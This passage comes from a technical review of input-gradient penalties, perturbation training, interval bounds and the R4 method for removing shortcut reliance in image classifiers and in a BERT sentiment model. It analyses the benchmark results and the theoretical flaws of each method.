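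Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient on one image also highlights places where the useful feature appears in other images. When they put the digit at the top of every image, the gradients on the meaningless block largely disappeared. They also analysed a simplified problem in which the signal can appear in any of several positions. They proved that, for a very wide network with one hidden layer, a maximum-margin classifier exists whose gradient is equally large at all of those positions, wherever the signal is.

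The gradient is correct here. The network has to recognise a digit in either half, so drawing part of a digit over the meaningless block could well change the output, even though blanking the block doesn't. The result matters for penalties whose mask moves from image to image, because penalising the gradient on the bottom half of one image can weaken a detector that the network needs for an image with its digit at the bottom.

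Shah and colleagues also tested natural images. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, kept either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked share, blanked the rest, and trained new networks on the resulting images. If large gradients mark useful pixels, keeping the highest-ranked pixels should give higher accuracy. For standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it gave lower accuracy than keeping the lowest-ranked pixels whenever less than 40% were kept. For simpler networks, the ranking was useful on house numbers but about as good as random on pictures of clothing. Gradients from adversarially trained networks ranked pixels well on all four datasets.

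This test is an imperfect measure of what the original network relied on, because the new network may learn from information in the remaining pixels that the original didn't use. The pattern of blanked pixels also depends on the original network's prediction, so the pattern itself may reveal the label.

### Changing the gradient but not the prediction

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how unstable a fixed network's gradient can be. They searched for barely visible changes to a photograph that would make its gradient map resemble that of a different photograph while keeping the output constant. On 100 images and a standard ImageNet network, the altered maps closely resembled their targets, every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

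Dombrowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which the output is constant, so its direction changes as that surface curves. They prove that the change is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. ReLU networks have sharp kinks, where this curvature is unlimited. When the researchers computed the map with a smooth approximation in place of the ReLUs, they largely recovered the original map.

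Unlike ordinary X-rays, these inputs were chosen by an optimiser to mislead. But training with a gradient penalty also optimises the gradient, and it can exploit the same kind of freedom by changing the weights. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove that when the data occupy a low-dimensional surface in the space of possible inputs, two models can agree on all of the data and still have almost unrelated gradients, because training determines slopes only along the surface.

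If a shortcut varies continuously in the training data and the label varies with it, the data determine the slope of the network's output with respect to the shortcut. The penalty on that slope then conflicts with the loss, and the network has to rely less on the shortcut. If the shortcut takes only two widely separated values, the data don't determine the slope at either one, so the network can flatten its output around both values without increasing the loss and still rely on the shortcut.

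### Replies in favour of the gradient

The gradient is exact for sufficiently small changes to the input, and in a linear model it is exact for changes of any size. The counterexamples arise when people use the gradient to draw conclusions about larger changes, or about inputs where they haven't measured it.

The penalty has also restored accuracy in tests that don't rely on gradients. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022), Ross and colleagues' penalty raised accuracy on a version of Decoy MNIST from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same as training without patches. On a similar dataset of clothing pictures, it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4%, compared with 89.1% without patches. A network that still relied heavily on the patch could not have reached these accuracies.

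Other methods of measuring importance gave a less flattering picture of the same networks. Friedrich and colleagues scored how strongly each method highlighted the patch on Decoy MNIST:

| Method | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| GradCAM, based on a late layer of the network | 38.7% | 13.3% |
| LIME, based on outputs for altered copies of the image | 59.8% | 32.1% |

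They describe this as overfitting to the method used in training. Since accuracy had fully recovered, the remaining LIME score probably reflects either a dependence too small to change many predictions or LIME's imprecision. On a set of skin-cancer images, the gradient score halved, from 33.2% to 16.6%, while accuracy hardly changed (88.4% and 88.1%). Friedrich and colleagues count this as an improvement in the model's explanations. But training had directly minimised the gradient, so the lower score isn't evidence that the predictions depend less on the shortcut.

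Some forms of training also make the gradient a better measure of how much a network relies on an input. Adebayo, Stanton and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying regularization schemes that make feature attributions faithful*, generated artificial protein sequences in which a known run of amino acids determined the label. Every sequence also contained a similar-looking distractor that did not affect the label. They trained networks to near-perfect accuracy and measured what share of the positions with the largest gradients lay in the run that determined the label. The columns give the three properties the networks predicted.

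| Training | Helix | Turn | Sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Dropout (switching off random units) | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Weight decay | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Random noise on the inputs | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Adversarial training | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between noise and weight decay is large, but the reporting is untidy. The results for low and medium noise are identical in all but one entry, and the text elsewhere gives a score of 0.12 for networks without regularisation. Adebayo and colleagues found that weight decay above 0.1 hurt performance, which suggests that the strength of 1 in Heo and colleagues' toy problem could hurt performance on other tasks. The comparison is loose because the optimisers and tasks differ.

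Noise helps because it makes the network fit the region around each training point, so the data determine the slope there. The noise has to be large enough to reach the other values of the shortcut, or the slope will stay small and hide the dependence. For a shortcut that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best prediction from $x_2$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is $1/(1 + e^{-(x_2 - 0.5)/\sigma^2})$. At $x_2 = 0$ its slope is practically zero for $\sigma = 0.1$, 0.04 for $\sigma = 0.3$ and 0.42 for $\sigma = 0.5$.

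### Checks for hidden dependence

The most direct check is to swap the chosen coordinates between examples and record how much the output changes. For $g$, swapping a 0 for a 1 changes the output by 1, which reveals the step. Each swap takes one extra forward pass and needs no new labels. It is best to pair examples from different hospitals or classes and to look at the largest changes as well as the average. A pasted token can also change the output by leaving visible edges, so it helps to compare the results with swaps of random patches, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

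Swaps test only values that occur in the data. Sweeping the chosen coordinates over their range, with everything else fixed, also detects responses to the values in between. For one coordinate, plotting the output at 11 evenly spaced values is enough to reveal the step in $g$. Sweeping 900 pixels independently is impossible, but it is easy to vary a token's brightness or blend one token into another. The difference between the highest and lowest output is a more useful summary than the difference between the outputs at the two ends of the sweep, which may be zero even if the output rises and falls in the middle.

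The gradient becomes reliable again if the developer averages it along such a path. For any change $\delta$ in the chosen coordinates,

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla_x f(x + t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt.$$

The function $g$ has slope 5 at two of the ten evenly spaced midpoints from 0.05 to 0.95, and its average slope over all ten is exactly 1. Integrated gradients, an attribution method that uses this average, scored between 0.83 and 0.86 in Adebayo and colleagues' tests even without regularisation. Subtracting two outputs is a simpler way to find the total change, but the average is useful for showing which pixels contributed to it.

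A sweep should include changes as large as those expected in use. Heo and colleagues trained networks to recognise diseased leaves, then added increasingly strong noise to the background, the chosen region. With the weakest noise, average accuracy was 71.6% for the network trained with a gradient penalty and 59.8% for the one trained ordinarily. With the strongest noise, it was 56.1% and 55.8%. On the class each network handled worse, the penalty's advantage shrank from 23 points to 13. Strong noise can disrupt a network for other reasons, but we would expect this pattern if the penalty protects mainly against small changes.

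The third check is to train another network without the chosen coordinates and compare the two on ordinary held-out data, where the shortcut still works. If the penalised network does clearly better, it is probably getting information from the inputs it should ignore. In the running example, a model without $x_2$ has an error of 0.5, and a model with a budget of 0.1 has an error of 0.405. A network that depends on $x_2$ through a step would have an even lower error. This comparison needs no data from a new hospital, but it can't show whether the extra information is a shortcut or something useful that an imprecise mask covered. Both networks need several training runs, because a difference of a point or two can come from the random starting weights.

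## Does training on perturbed inputs work better than a gradient penalty?

Perturbation training alters the chosen coordinates of each training input and fits the network to the original label, so it acts on changes in the network's output rather than on its derivatives. The two approaches are nearly equivalent only when the alterations are very small. In the benchmarks by Heo and colleagues and by Ghitu and colleagues, the best results mostly came from methods that cover a whole region around each input, some of them combined with a gradient penalty.

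### Random noise and the squared penalty

Suppose training adds independent noise $\xi_i$ with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ to each chosen coordinate, and the loss is the squared error. Expanding the output to second order in the noise and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(f(x + m\odot\xi) - y)^2\big] \approx (f(x)-y)^2 + \sigma^2\lVert g(x)\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\,(f(x)-y)\sum_i m_i\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

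The middle term is the squared gradient penalty with $\lambda = \sigma^2$. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived this result for noise on every input and showed why the last term, which can be negative, drops out. With little noise, the best network outputs roughly the average label for each input, so $f(x) - y$ averages to almost zero over the labels that could accompany $x$. What remains is of order $\sigma^4$. (Bishop's printed formula has half of the last term, a slip that makes no difference once the term is gone.)

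The argument requires small noise and a network flexible enough to reach the average label. Limiting sensitivity makes the first condition hard to meet. In the running example, the average label given both inputs is $x_2$, and the noise is meant to move the model away from it. Reducing $w_2$ to 0.1 requires $\sigma^2 = 4.5$, a standard deviation of 2.1, while the shortcut's own standard deviation is 1. The equivalence is exact for a linear model at any noise level because the model has no second derivatives, but in a deep network, noise this large is well outside the range where the expansion is accurate.

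That can be an advantage. The step function in the previous section is flat at both training values, 0 and 1, so its gradient penalty is zero. Starting from 0, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ almost never carries the input past the middle of the step, but noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ does so 16% of the time. The output is then closer to the wrong label, which raises the loss, and removing the step would lower it.

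For cross-entropy with two classes, Bishop's penalty is $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert m\odot\nabla p\rVert^2/(p(1-p))$. In terms of the margin $d$, this equals

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\lVert m\odot\nabla d\rVert^2.$$

Since $p(1-p)$ is small for confident predictions, small noise puts little pressure on them, much like a limit on the KL divergence.

### Worst-case changes and the dual norm

If each chosen coordinate may instead move by up to $\kappa$ in whichever direction hurts most, the dual-norm rule gives, to first order,

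$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x + m\odot\delta), y\big) \approx \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \kappa\,\lVert m\odot\nabla_x\ell\rVert_1.$$

This penalty acts on the gradient of the loss, which vanishes when the network fits the label perfectly. A shortcut often allows a perfect fit, so the terms that the approximation drops can matter most. In the running example, let $r = y - f(x)$ be the error on one input. The worst change to $x_2$ raises the squared error to

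$$(|r| + \kappa|w_2|)^2 = r^2 + 2\kappa|r||w_2| + \kappa^2w_2^2.$$

The model that relies entirely on the shortcut has $r = 0$, so the first-order term is zero and only the dropped term, $\kappa^2w_2^2$, penalizes it.

If $y$ and $n$ are normally distributed, averaging over the data and choosing the best $w_1$ leaves

$$\frac{(1-w_2)^2}{2} + \frac{2\kappa}{\sqrt\pi}\,w_2(1-w_2) + \kappa^2w_2^2$$

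to minimise over $w_2$ between 0 and 1. The solution is $w_2 = 1$ for $\kappa$ below 0.56 and $w_2 = 0$ for $\kappa$ above 0.89.

| Size of change ($\sigma$ or $\kappa$) | $w_2$, random noise | $w_2$, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 0.10 | 0 |

Random noise weakens the shortcut gradually, while worst-case training has no effect when $\kappa$ is small and removes the shortcut once $\kappa$ is large enough. Adding the loss on unaltered inputs with equal weight makes this change less abrupt, and the shortcut then disappears only at $\kappa = 1.77$. A developer who picks too small a $\kappa$ could still wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work.

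Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, use the same first-order argument to justify penalising the 1-norm of each output's gradient. They tested the penalty on MNIST, without a mask, against an attack that moves every pixel by 0.3 in a single step. With the largest penalty weight, their three networks classified 45%, 6% and 30% of the altered images correctly. Networks trained on such images classified 96%, 99% and 96% correctly. These networks had trained on the same attack used in the test, which gave them an advantage, but the gap is very large.

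Seck and colleagues also propose penalising the gradient at both the original and the altered image, arguing that the output must then be almost constant between them. This doesn't follow unless the two images are close and the slope changes slowly, since a step function can have zero gradient at both images and still jump between them. Adding a penalty to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack for two of the three networks. But it is hard to know what this part of the experiment measured, because they penalised the gradient of the sum of the outputs to save time. If the outputs are probabilities, their sum is always 1 and its gradient is zero. If they are logits, a network can change the sum without changing any prediction.

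### Noise, search and intervals

Heo and colleagues add a second loss to the ordinary one, computed on inputs whose chosen coordinates have changed:

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + c\max_{|\delta_i|\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x + m\odot\delta), y\big).$$

The exact maximum is out of reach for a deep network, so they try three substitutes.

The simplest perturbation is random noise. The loss is averaged over several Gaussian perturbations of the chosen coordinates during training. This covers typical changes, but in high dimensions a random change rarely resembles the worst one.

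Projected gradient search looks for a bad change:

1. Start from the training image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the chosen pixels.
2. Move those pixels a short distance in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move any pixel that is now more than $\kappa$ from its original value back to that limit.
4. Repeat, seven times in all, and train on the resulting image.

The search may stop at a local maximum, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst case. It can also fail to start on the flat part of the step function, where the loss has no slope to follow, even if $\kappa$ is large enough to reach the step.

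Interval bounds give an upper bound on the maximum loss. The method replaces each chosen pixel with the interval $[x_i - \kappa, x_i + \kappa]$ and computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each unit could take. If a layer's inputs have midpoints $c_0$ and half-widths $r_0$, its outputs $Wx + b$ have midpoints $Wc_0 + b$ and half-widths $|W|r_0$, where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then acts on the two ends of each interval. At the last layer, training computes the loss from the lower bound on the correct class's logit and the upper bounds on all the other logits. If that loss is small, the network's actual loss is also small for every input within the intervals.

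The bound is loose because it ignores relations between units. Suppose two units both equal $x_2$ and the output is their difference, which is always zero. For $x_2$ between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives an output range of −2 to 2. The method therefore penalises networks in which contributions from the tag cancel, whereas a gradient penalty does not. Penalising these networks may help remove the tag from the early layers. But the bound gets looser with each layer, and Heo and colleagues recommend intervals only for networks of fewer than about four layers. They also start with $\kappa = 0$ and widen the intervals slowly during training.

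### Theorem 2 and coverage

Theorem 1 said that a gradient penalty needs a very smooth model. Theorem 2 is meant to show that perturbation training needs less smoothing. It uses the same Gaussian process with two inputs, where $x_2$ is the shortcut. Heo and colleagues count an input as covered if its loss is below a small threshold. Coverage, $C$, is the largest distance along $x_2$ from any input to the nearest covered one, so despite its name a smaller value is better. The theorem states that

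$$|f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1, x_2)| \le 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}.$$

Here $\alpha/\beta$ is the average of $1/\theta^2$ and falls as the model gets smoother, $f_{\max}$ is the largest output, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance along $x_2$ from an input to its nearest training point. The proof first bounds the slope by $\delta_{\max}f_{\max}/\theta^2$. Moving from any input to the nearest covered one changes the output by at most this bound times $C$, and comparing two inputs doubles that limit.

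The limit on the slope does not always hold. The fitted function is a sum of bumps centred on the training points, and the proof works only if all the bumps have the same sign. For example, with $\theta = 1$ and two training points that differ only in the shortcut, one at $x_2 = -1$ with label 1 and the other at $x_2 = 1$ with label −1, the limit on the slope's magnitude is 1, but the fitted function has a slope of −1.40 at $x_2 = 0$.

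A simpler version of the idea holds. Let $L$ be the output's largest slope along $x_2$, and suppose that outputs at covered inputs with the same $x_1$ differ by at most $\tau$. If every input has a covered one within distance $C$ at the same $x_1$, then changing $x_2$ moves the output by at most $2LC + \tau$. The tolerance $\tau$ is necessary because outputs can differ even when the loss is small. Heo and colleagues' bound doesn't allow for this, since it becomes zero when $C$ does. Perturbation training can lower $C$ without lowering $L$, which a penalty at the training points cannot do.

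This works well for a single input. For the 900 pixels of a token, no practical number of random or searched perturbations includes a point near every combination of values, so $C$ stays large. Interval bounds can cover the whole box at once, but they are useful only if they are tight enough.

### The 2023 benchmark

Heo and colleagues compared the methods on four image datasets:

- In their Decoy-MNIST, half of each image holds a digit and the other half a simple colour feature that reveals the label, and the halves swap places at random. In the test images the colour points to a different, random label. This is much harder than Ross and colleagues' version with a small corner patch.
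- The plant images show healthy and diseased leaves, and the mask covers the background. The test images have a uniform background.
- The skin-lesion images show cancerous and benign lesions. About half of the benign images contain a colourful patch, which the mask covers.
- Their subset of Salient ImageNet has six classes of ordinary photographs, with masks over the irrelevant regions.

Each cell gives average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second, except for Salient ImageNet, where the second number is relative core sensitivity. This score compares how much accuracy falls when noise is added to irrelevant regions with how much it falls when noise is added to relevant ones. The score is 0 when the two drops are equal, and its maximum is 100.

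| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Skin lesions | Plant | Salient ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 / 10.5 | 77.3 / 55.9 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 96.4 / 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 / 46.2 | 76.4 / 60.2 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 88.3 / 52.5 |
| Random noise | 29.5 / 19.5 | 77.1 / 55.2 | 76.3 / 64.5 | not reported |
| Gradient search | 67.6 / 51.4 | 78.7 / 64.4 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 93.8 / 58.7 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 / 47.6 | 75.1 / 64.2 | 76.6 / 73.8 | not reported |
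| Search and penalty | 96.9 / 95.8 | 79.6 / 67.5 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 94.6 / 65.0 |
| Intervals and penalty | 96.9 / 95.0 | 78.4 / 65.2 | 81.7 / 80.1 | not reported |

On Decoy-MNIST, search alone did no better than the penalty on average, but combining them came close to solving the problem. Heo and colleagues suggest that with so many irrelevant pixels, the search misses the worst change and the penalty makes up for it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty helped intervals just as much, and they involve no search. Two other penalties based on attribution methods also helped search. One of them reached only 14.5% alone, no better than ordinary training, yet raised search from 67.6% to 84.8%. But a penalty on the attention maps of a small vision transformer added nothing to search.

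The comparison between the penalty and search is less certain than it looks in the table. In a separate set of runs with different penalty weights, the penalty's average accuracy ranged from 39.2% to 64.1%, below the 72.5% in the main results. The 64.1% run has exactly the same means and spreads as a different method in the main results, which looks like a copying error. Search ranged from 57.0% to 74.6% as $\kappa$ went from 1 to 5. The evidence for combining the two is stronger, since the combination reached at least 93.8% at every $\kappa$ in that range. The researchers also tuned all the methods on validation images whose colours did not match their labels, which a developer can't do with data only from the original hospitals.

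Search has its clearest advantage on the plant data, where its worst-group accuracy was ten points higher than the penalty's and varied little between the three runs. Adding a penalty to search slightly lowered the score there, contrary to the paper's statement that combining methods works better than using either alone on every dataset. The skin-lesion results are much noisier. The penalty scored 60.2% with a standard deviation of 7.4 points, so three runs are too few to tell whether search, at 64.4%, is better.

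Heo and colleagues also tested how much the skin-lesion networks still depended on the patches by replacing the patches in benign images with the image's average colour. Accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with search, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the one trained with intervals. These figures vary by about 17 points between runs, but accuracy should barely have changed if the networks ignored the patches. The network trained with search was trained on altered patches, but evidently not on ones that resembled bare skin.

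### What the penalty did to relevant features

Heo and colleagues also measured input gradients on the Decoy-MNIST training images. In absolute terms, the masked gradient was far smaller with the gradient penalty, with a median size of 0.0023 compared with 6.7 for interval bounds. But relative to the gradient on the digit, it was smaller with interval bounds, with a median ratio of 0.05 compared with 0.26 for the penalty.

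Dividing one median by the other puts the gradient on the digit at about 0.009 for the penalised network and 130 for the interval-trained one. These estimates are rough, since a ratio of medians need not equal the median ratio, but the penalty had clearly flattened the response to the digit as well as the colour, and the colour still counted for more relative to the digit. Scale matters less for accuracy, because multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change which class the network predicts. A developer who checked only the masked gradient would therefore have chosen the wrong network.

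On the skin-lesion data, training took 2.3 times as long with the penalty as ordinary training, 2.2 times as long with intervals and 4.9 times as long with search. Combined with the penalty, intervals took 3.5 times as long and search 7.0 times. Intervals were a little over twice as fast as search here, although Heo and colleagues write that they are ten times faster. Search is slower because every weight update includes seven extra passes through the network and back.

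### Bounding the gradient throughout a region

Ghitu and colleagues keep the gradient penalty but apply it to a neighbourhood of each training input. Their method, R4 (for "robustly right for the right reasons"), minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\kappa}\big\lVert m\odot\nabla_xf(x + m\odot\xi)\big\rVert_2.$$

Suppose training brings this maximum down to $B$. The straight line from $x$ to any allowed $x + \delta$ stays in the neighbourhood, so the mean value theorem gives, as before,

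$$|f(x+\delta) - f(x)| \le B\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le B\kappa.$$

Integrating the slope along the line gives the same limit for ReLU networks, even though they have kinks. Ghitu and colleagues get the looser limit $B\kappa(1 + \kappa/2)$ because of the invalid second-derivative step described in the previous section. With $B = 0.05$ and $\kappa = 1$, their limit on the output change is 0.075 instead of 0.05.

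The error also affects their case against earlier methods. Interval bounds limit the whole change in the output, including every higher-order term, so, contrary to their argument, combining intervals with a gradient penalty does not leave the second-order term uncontrolled. In a linear model, if no change of length up to $\kappa$ in the irrelevant inputs moves the output by more than $\tau$, the irrelevant weights have a norm of at most $\tau/\kappa$, however many there are. Their argument about linear models instead lets these weights grow with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs under interval training.

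R4 has three versions, which correspond to Heo and colleagues' three methods. Rand-R4 samples points in the neighbourhood and uses the largest value it finds. Adv-R4 searches for the worst point by gradient ascent. This search would have no direction to follow if it used the logits of a ReLU network, because their slope is constant between kinks. Differentiating a probability or the loss instead avoids this problem.

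Cert-R4 computes intervals for the gradient itself. A backward pass uses multiplications and additions, like a forward pass, but also needs the slope of each unit. A ReLU's slope is 0 if its input interval is entirely negative, 1 if it is entirely positive, and somewhere in $[0, 1]$ otherwise. For the step function $5[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.4) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.6)]$ at $x_2 = 0$, both units stay off in a neighbourhood of $\kappa = 0.3$, so the gradient interval contains only zero. At $\kappa = 0.5$ the first unit may switch on, and the interval becomes $[0, 5]$, which reveals the step. At $\kappa = 0.7$ either unit may be on, and the interval widens to $[-5, 5]$, although the true slope is never negative.

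The formulas for the three versions don't match this objective, because they penalise how much the gradient changes within the neighbourhood rather than how large it is. A linear model's gradient is the same at every input, so the running example's shortcut model, with $w_2 = 1$, would incur no penalty. To enforce the guarantee, training must either also penalise the gradient at the original input or instead penalise the largest absolute value in the gradient interval.

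### Results for R4

Ghitu and colleagues used Ross and colleagues' Decoy MNIST, which has patches in the image corners, Decoy DERM, a set of skin images with similar artificial patches, and the plant and skin-lesion data. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | Skin lesions | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 | 48.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
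| Intervals and penalty | 88.1 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

Cert-R4 did best on three of the four. On skin lesions, Cert-R4 led intervals with a penalty by well under its standard deviation of 9.2 points, and Rand-R4 scored higher than both. Rand-R4's plant result varied by 29 points between runs, so it is nearly uninformative. On Salient ImageNet, Adv-R4 raised relative core sensitivity from 48.5 to 68.5 with no loss of accuracy, while the ordinary penalty reached 51.6 and lost 3.6 points of accuracy. The researchers did not report a Cert-R4 result there.

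The benchmarks share two authors, Piratla and Wicker, so they don't confirm each other independently. The gap between Cert-R4 and the gradient penalty is smaller when results from other papers are included. On Decoy MNIST, Cert-R4's average accuracy was 97.0%, compared with 92.2% for the penalty. But Ross and colleagues reached about 96% with the penalty alone, and Friedrich and colleagues reached 98.8% on their version of the dataset. The networks and settings differ, but a well-tuned penalty seems to be enough when the shortcut is a small patch. On the plant data, Heo and colleagues reported 80.1% for intervals with a penalty, which is much closer to Cert-R4's 82.3% than the 76.0% in the later comparison.

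When Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of Decoy MNIST images with masks, the methods that used weight decay hardly changed in accuracy, but changing the weight decay itself made a large difference. They suspect that in much of the earlier work weight decay accounted for most of the methods' success, or was at least indispensable. Cert-R4 needed no weight decay on this dataset, and its accuracy collapsed only when no image had a mask, as we would expect if the masks were responsible for its success.

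Cert-R4 also preserved more of the network's response to useful inputs. Ghitu and colleagues measured the average width of the gradient intervals, or how far the gradient could vary as the inputs change. On Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty gave a width of 4.4 for the patch and 7.7 for the rest of the image, while Cert-R4 gave 0.9 and 39.4. On skin lesions, the penalty reduced both widths to about 0.002, compared with about 0.4 for ordinary training. This agrees with Heo and colleagues' finding that the penalty can reduce sensitivity to all inputs. The widths are imperfect evidence, since a function can depend heavily on an input and still have a constant gradient.

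Errors in the masks mattered more than the number of masks. Enlarging the masks did the most harm because they then covered useful pixels. Shrinking them had little effect. According to the paper, masks on 20% of the images are enough.

Interval arithmetic takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass, but scaling is the harder problem. Cert-R4's accuracy on Decoy DERM dropped quickly when the researchers made the network larger or smaller than the one they had tuned. They trained the paper's largest image model, a pretrained ResNet-18, with only the sampling and search versions, which give no guarantee.

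### A multiplier for every perturbation

Worst-case training can also be written as a constrained problem. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, introduce a number $t(x, y)$ for each example and minimise its average, subject to

$$\ell\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) \le t(x, y) \quad\text{for every allowed } \delta.$$

The smallest $t$ that satisfies this is the worst-case loss. Each possible perturbation adds one constraint, so there are infinitely many. An optimisation problem with infinitely many constraints but finitely many variables is called semi-infinite.

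Each constraint gets its own multiplier, $\lambda(\delta \mid x, y) \ge 0$. For one example, the Lagrangian is

$$t + \int\lambda(\delta)\big[\ell(f(x+\delta), y) - t\big]\,d\delta.$$

The coefficient of $t$ is $1 - \int\lambda(\delta)\,d\delta$. Unless this is zero, changing $t$ can lower the Lagrangian without limit, so the multipliers must integrate to 1. They therefore form a probability density over perturbations, and the problem becomes finding the density with the highest average loss. Random noise is a fixed and usually poor density. Gradient search is an attempt to put all the weight on a single point.

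Robey and colleagues derive a family of densities between these extremes:

$$\lambda^\star(\delta) = \frac{\big[\ell(f(x+\delta), y) - \mu\big]_+}{\gamma},$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero and $\mu$ makes the total 1. For example, suppose there are only three possible perturbations, with losses 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. With $\gamma = 1.2$ we get $\mu = 0.1$ and weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. With $\gamma = 0.4$ we get $\mu = 0.5$, and all the weight falls on the worst one. A larger $\gamma$ spreads training over more of the harmful changes, but the average loss then falls below the true maximum.

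Their algorithm, DALE, approximates such a density by adding random noise to each step of a gradient search. It also limits the loss on unaltered images to $\rho$ and learns a multiplier for that limit. They tested it on CIFAR-10 without masks, using small changes to every pixel. Standard adversarial training reached 83.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 48.1% under a 20-step attack. DALE reached 85.0% and 50.1% with $\rho = 0.8$, and 82.1% and 51.7% with $\rho = 1.0$.

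Robey and colleagues credit part of this to the learned multiplier, because fixed weights between 0.1 and 1 gave at most 49.5% accuracy under attack. The smallest weight they tried gave that result, with 86.4% accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy under attack mostly rose as the weight fell, so an even smaller fixed weight might have matched the learned multiplier. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for learning the multiplier.

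DALE minimises the worst-case loss subject to a limit on the ordinary loss. For a hospital tag, it makes more sense to minimise the ordinary loss and limit the change in output, requiring $|f(x + m\odot\delta) - f(x)| \le \varepsilon$ for every allowed $\delta$. The multipliers then no longer have to add up to 1, and they are zero wherever the output changes by less than the budget $\varepsilon$. Suppose the only possible changes are three replacement tokens, which move the predicted probability by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.12. With a budget of 0.05, only the third multiplier rises. Training concentrates on that token until the network meets the limit, and it doesn't need a gradient with respect to the pixels.

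## Can such constraints be used on language models and for oversight?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens can't change gradually, as from "Spielberg" to "Jonah", so the output has no derivative with respect to a word. Developers can instead differentiate with respect to the numbers that represent the word inside the model, or limit how much the output differs between two texts, which doesn't require derivatives.

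### Gradients with respect to embeddings

The first layer of a language model replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The model's output is differentiable with respect to these numbers, so a mask can select every entry of a chosen word's embedding, and the gradient penalty works as it does for pixels.

If $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the embeddings of two words, replacing the first word with the second changes the output by roughly $\nabla_e f\cdot(e_b - e_a)$. This approximation may be poor because the two embeddings can be far apart, and the points between them usually don't correspond to any word. A tag that is either present or absent poses the same difficulty.

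Unlike pixels, embeddings are also weights. If training doubles every embedding and halves the weights that multiply them, the model gives the same output for every text, but the gradient with respect to the embeddings halves and the squared penalty falls to a quarter. Freezing the embeddings prevents this. Penalising $\nabla_e f\cdot(e_b - e_a)$ also works, because the rescaling leaves that product unchanged.

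Ghitu and colleagues tested R4, their penalty on the largest masked gradient in a neighbourhood, on BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. They inserted one of the two names at random in each test review.

A text's neighbourhood can't be a small ball, so it was built from word substitutions. Rand-R4 randomly replaces shortcut words with others from a list. Adv-R4 goes through the shortcut words in order and replaces each with the listed word that gives the largest gradient of the loss. Smoothed gradients, a simpler alternative, average the gradient over copies of the text in which some words are replaced with random ones.

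| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 71.4% | 64.7% |
| Penalty on smoothed gradients | 74.0% | 68.6% |
| Rand-R4 | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| Adv-R4 | 86.8% | 83.0% |

With ordinary training, BERT evidently learned to rely on the name and ignore the review. The penalty undid much of this, and Adv-R4 undid more. The worst-group figures are noisy, with standard deviations of 20 points for the penalty and 12 for Adv-R4, but the gap in average accuracy is much larger than the variation between runs. Ghitu and colleagues did not report a result on this dataset for training on reviews with swapped names and unchanged labels, a simpler method that might work as well. They also did not report a BERT result for Cert-R4, the version that provides a guarantee.

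A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no other input-gradient penalty applied to text, and none applied to a current frontier model. BERT is far smaller than frontier models, so it is unclear whether the method would work at their scale.

### Constraints on paired texts

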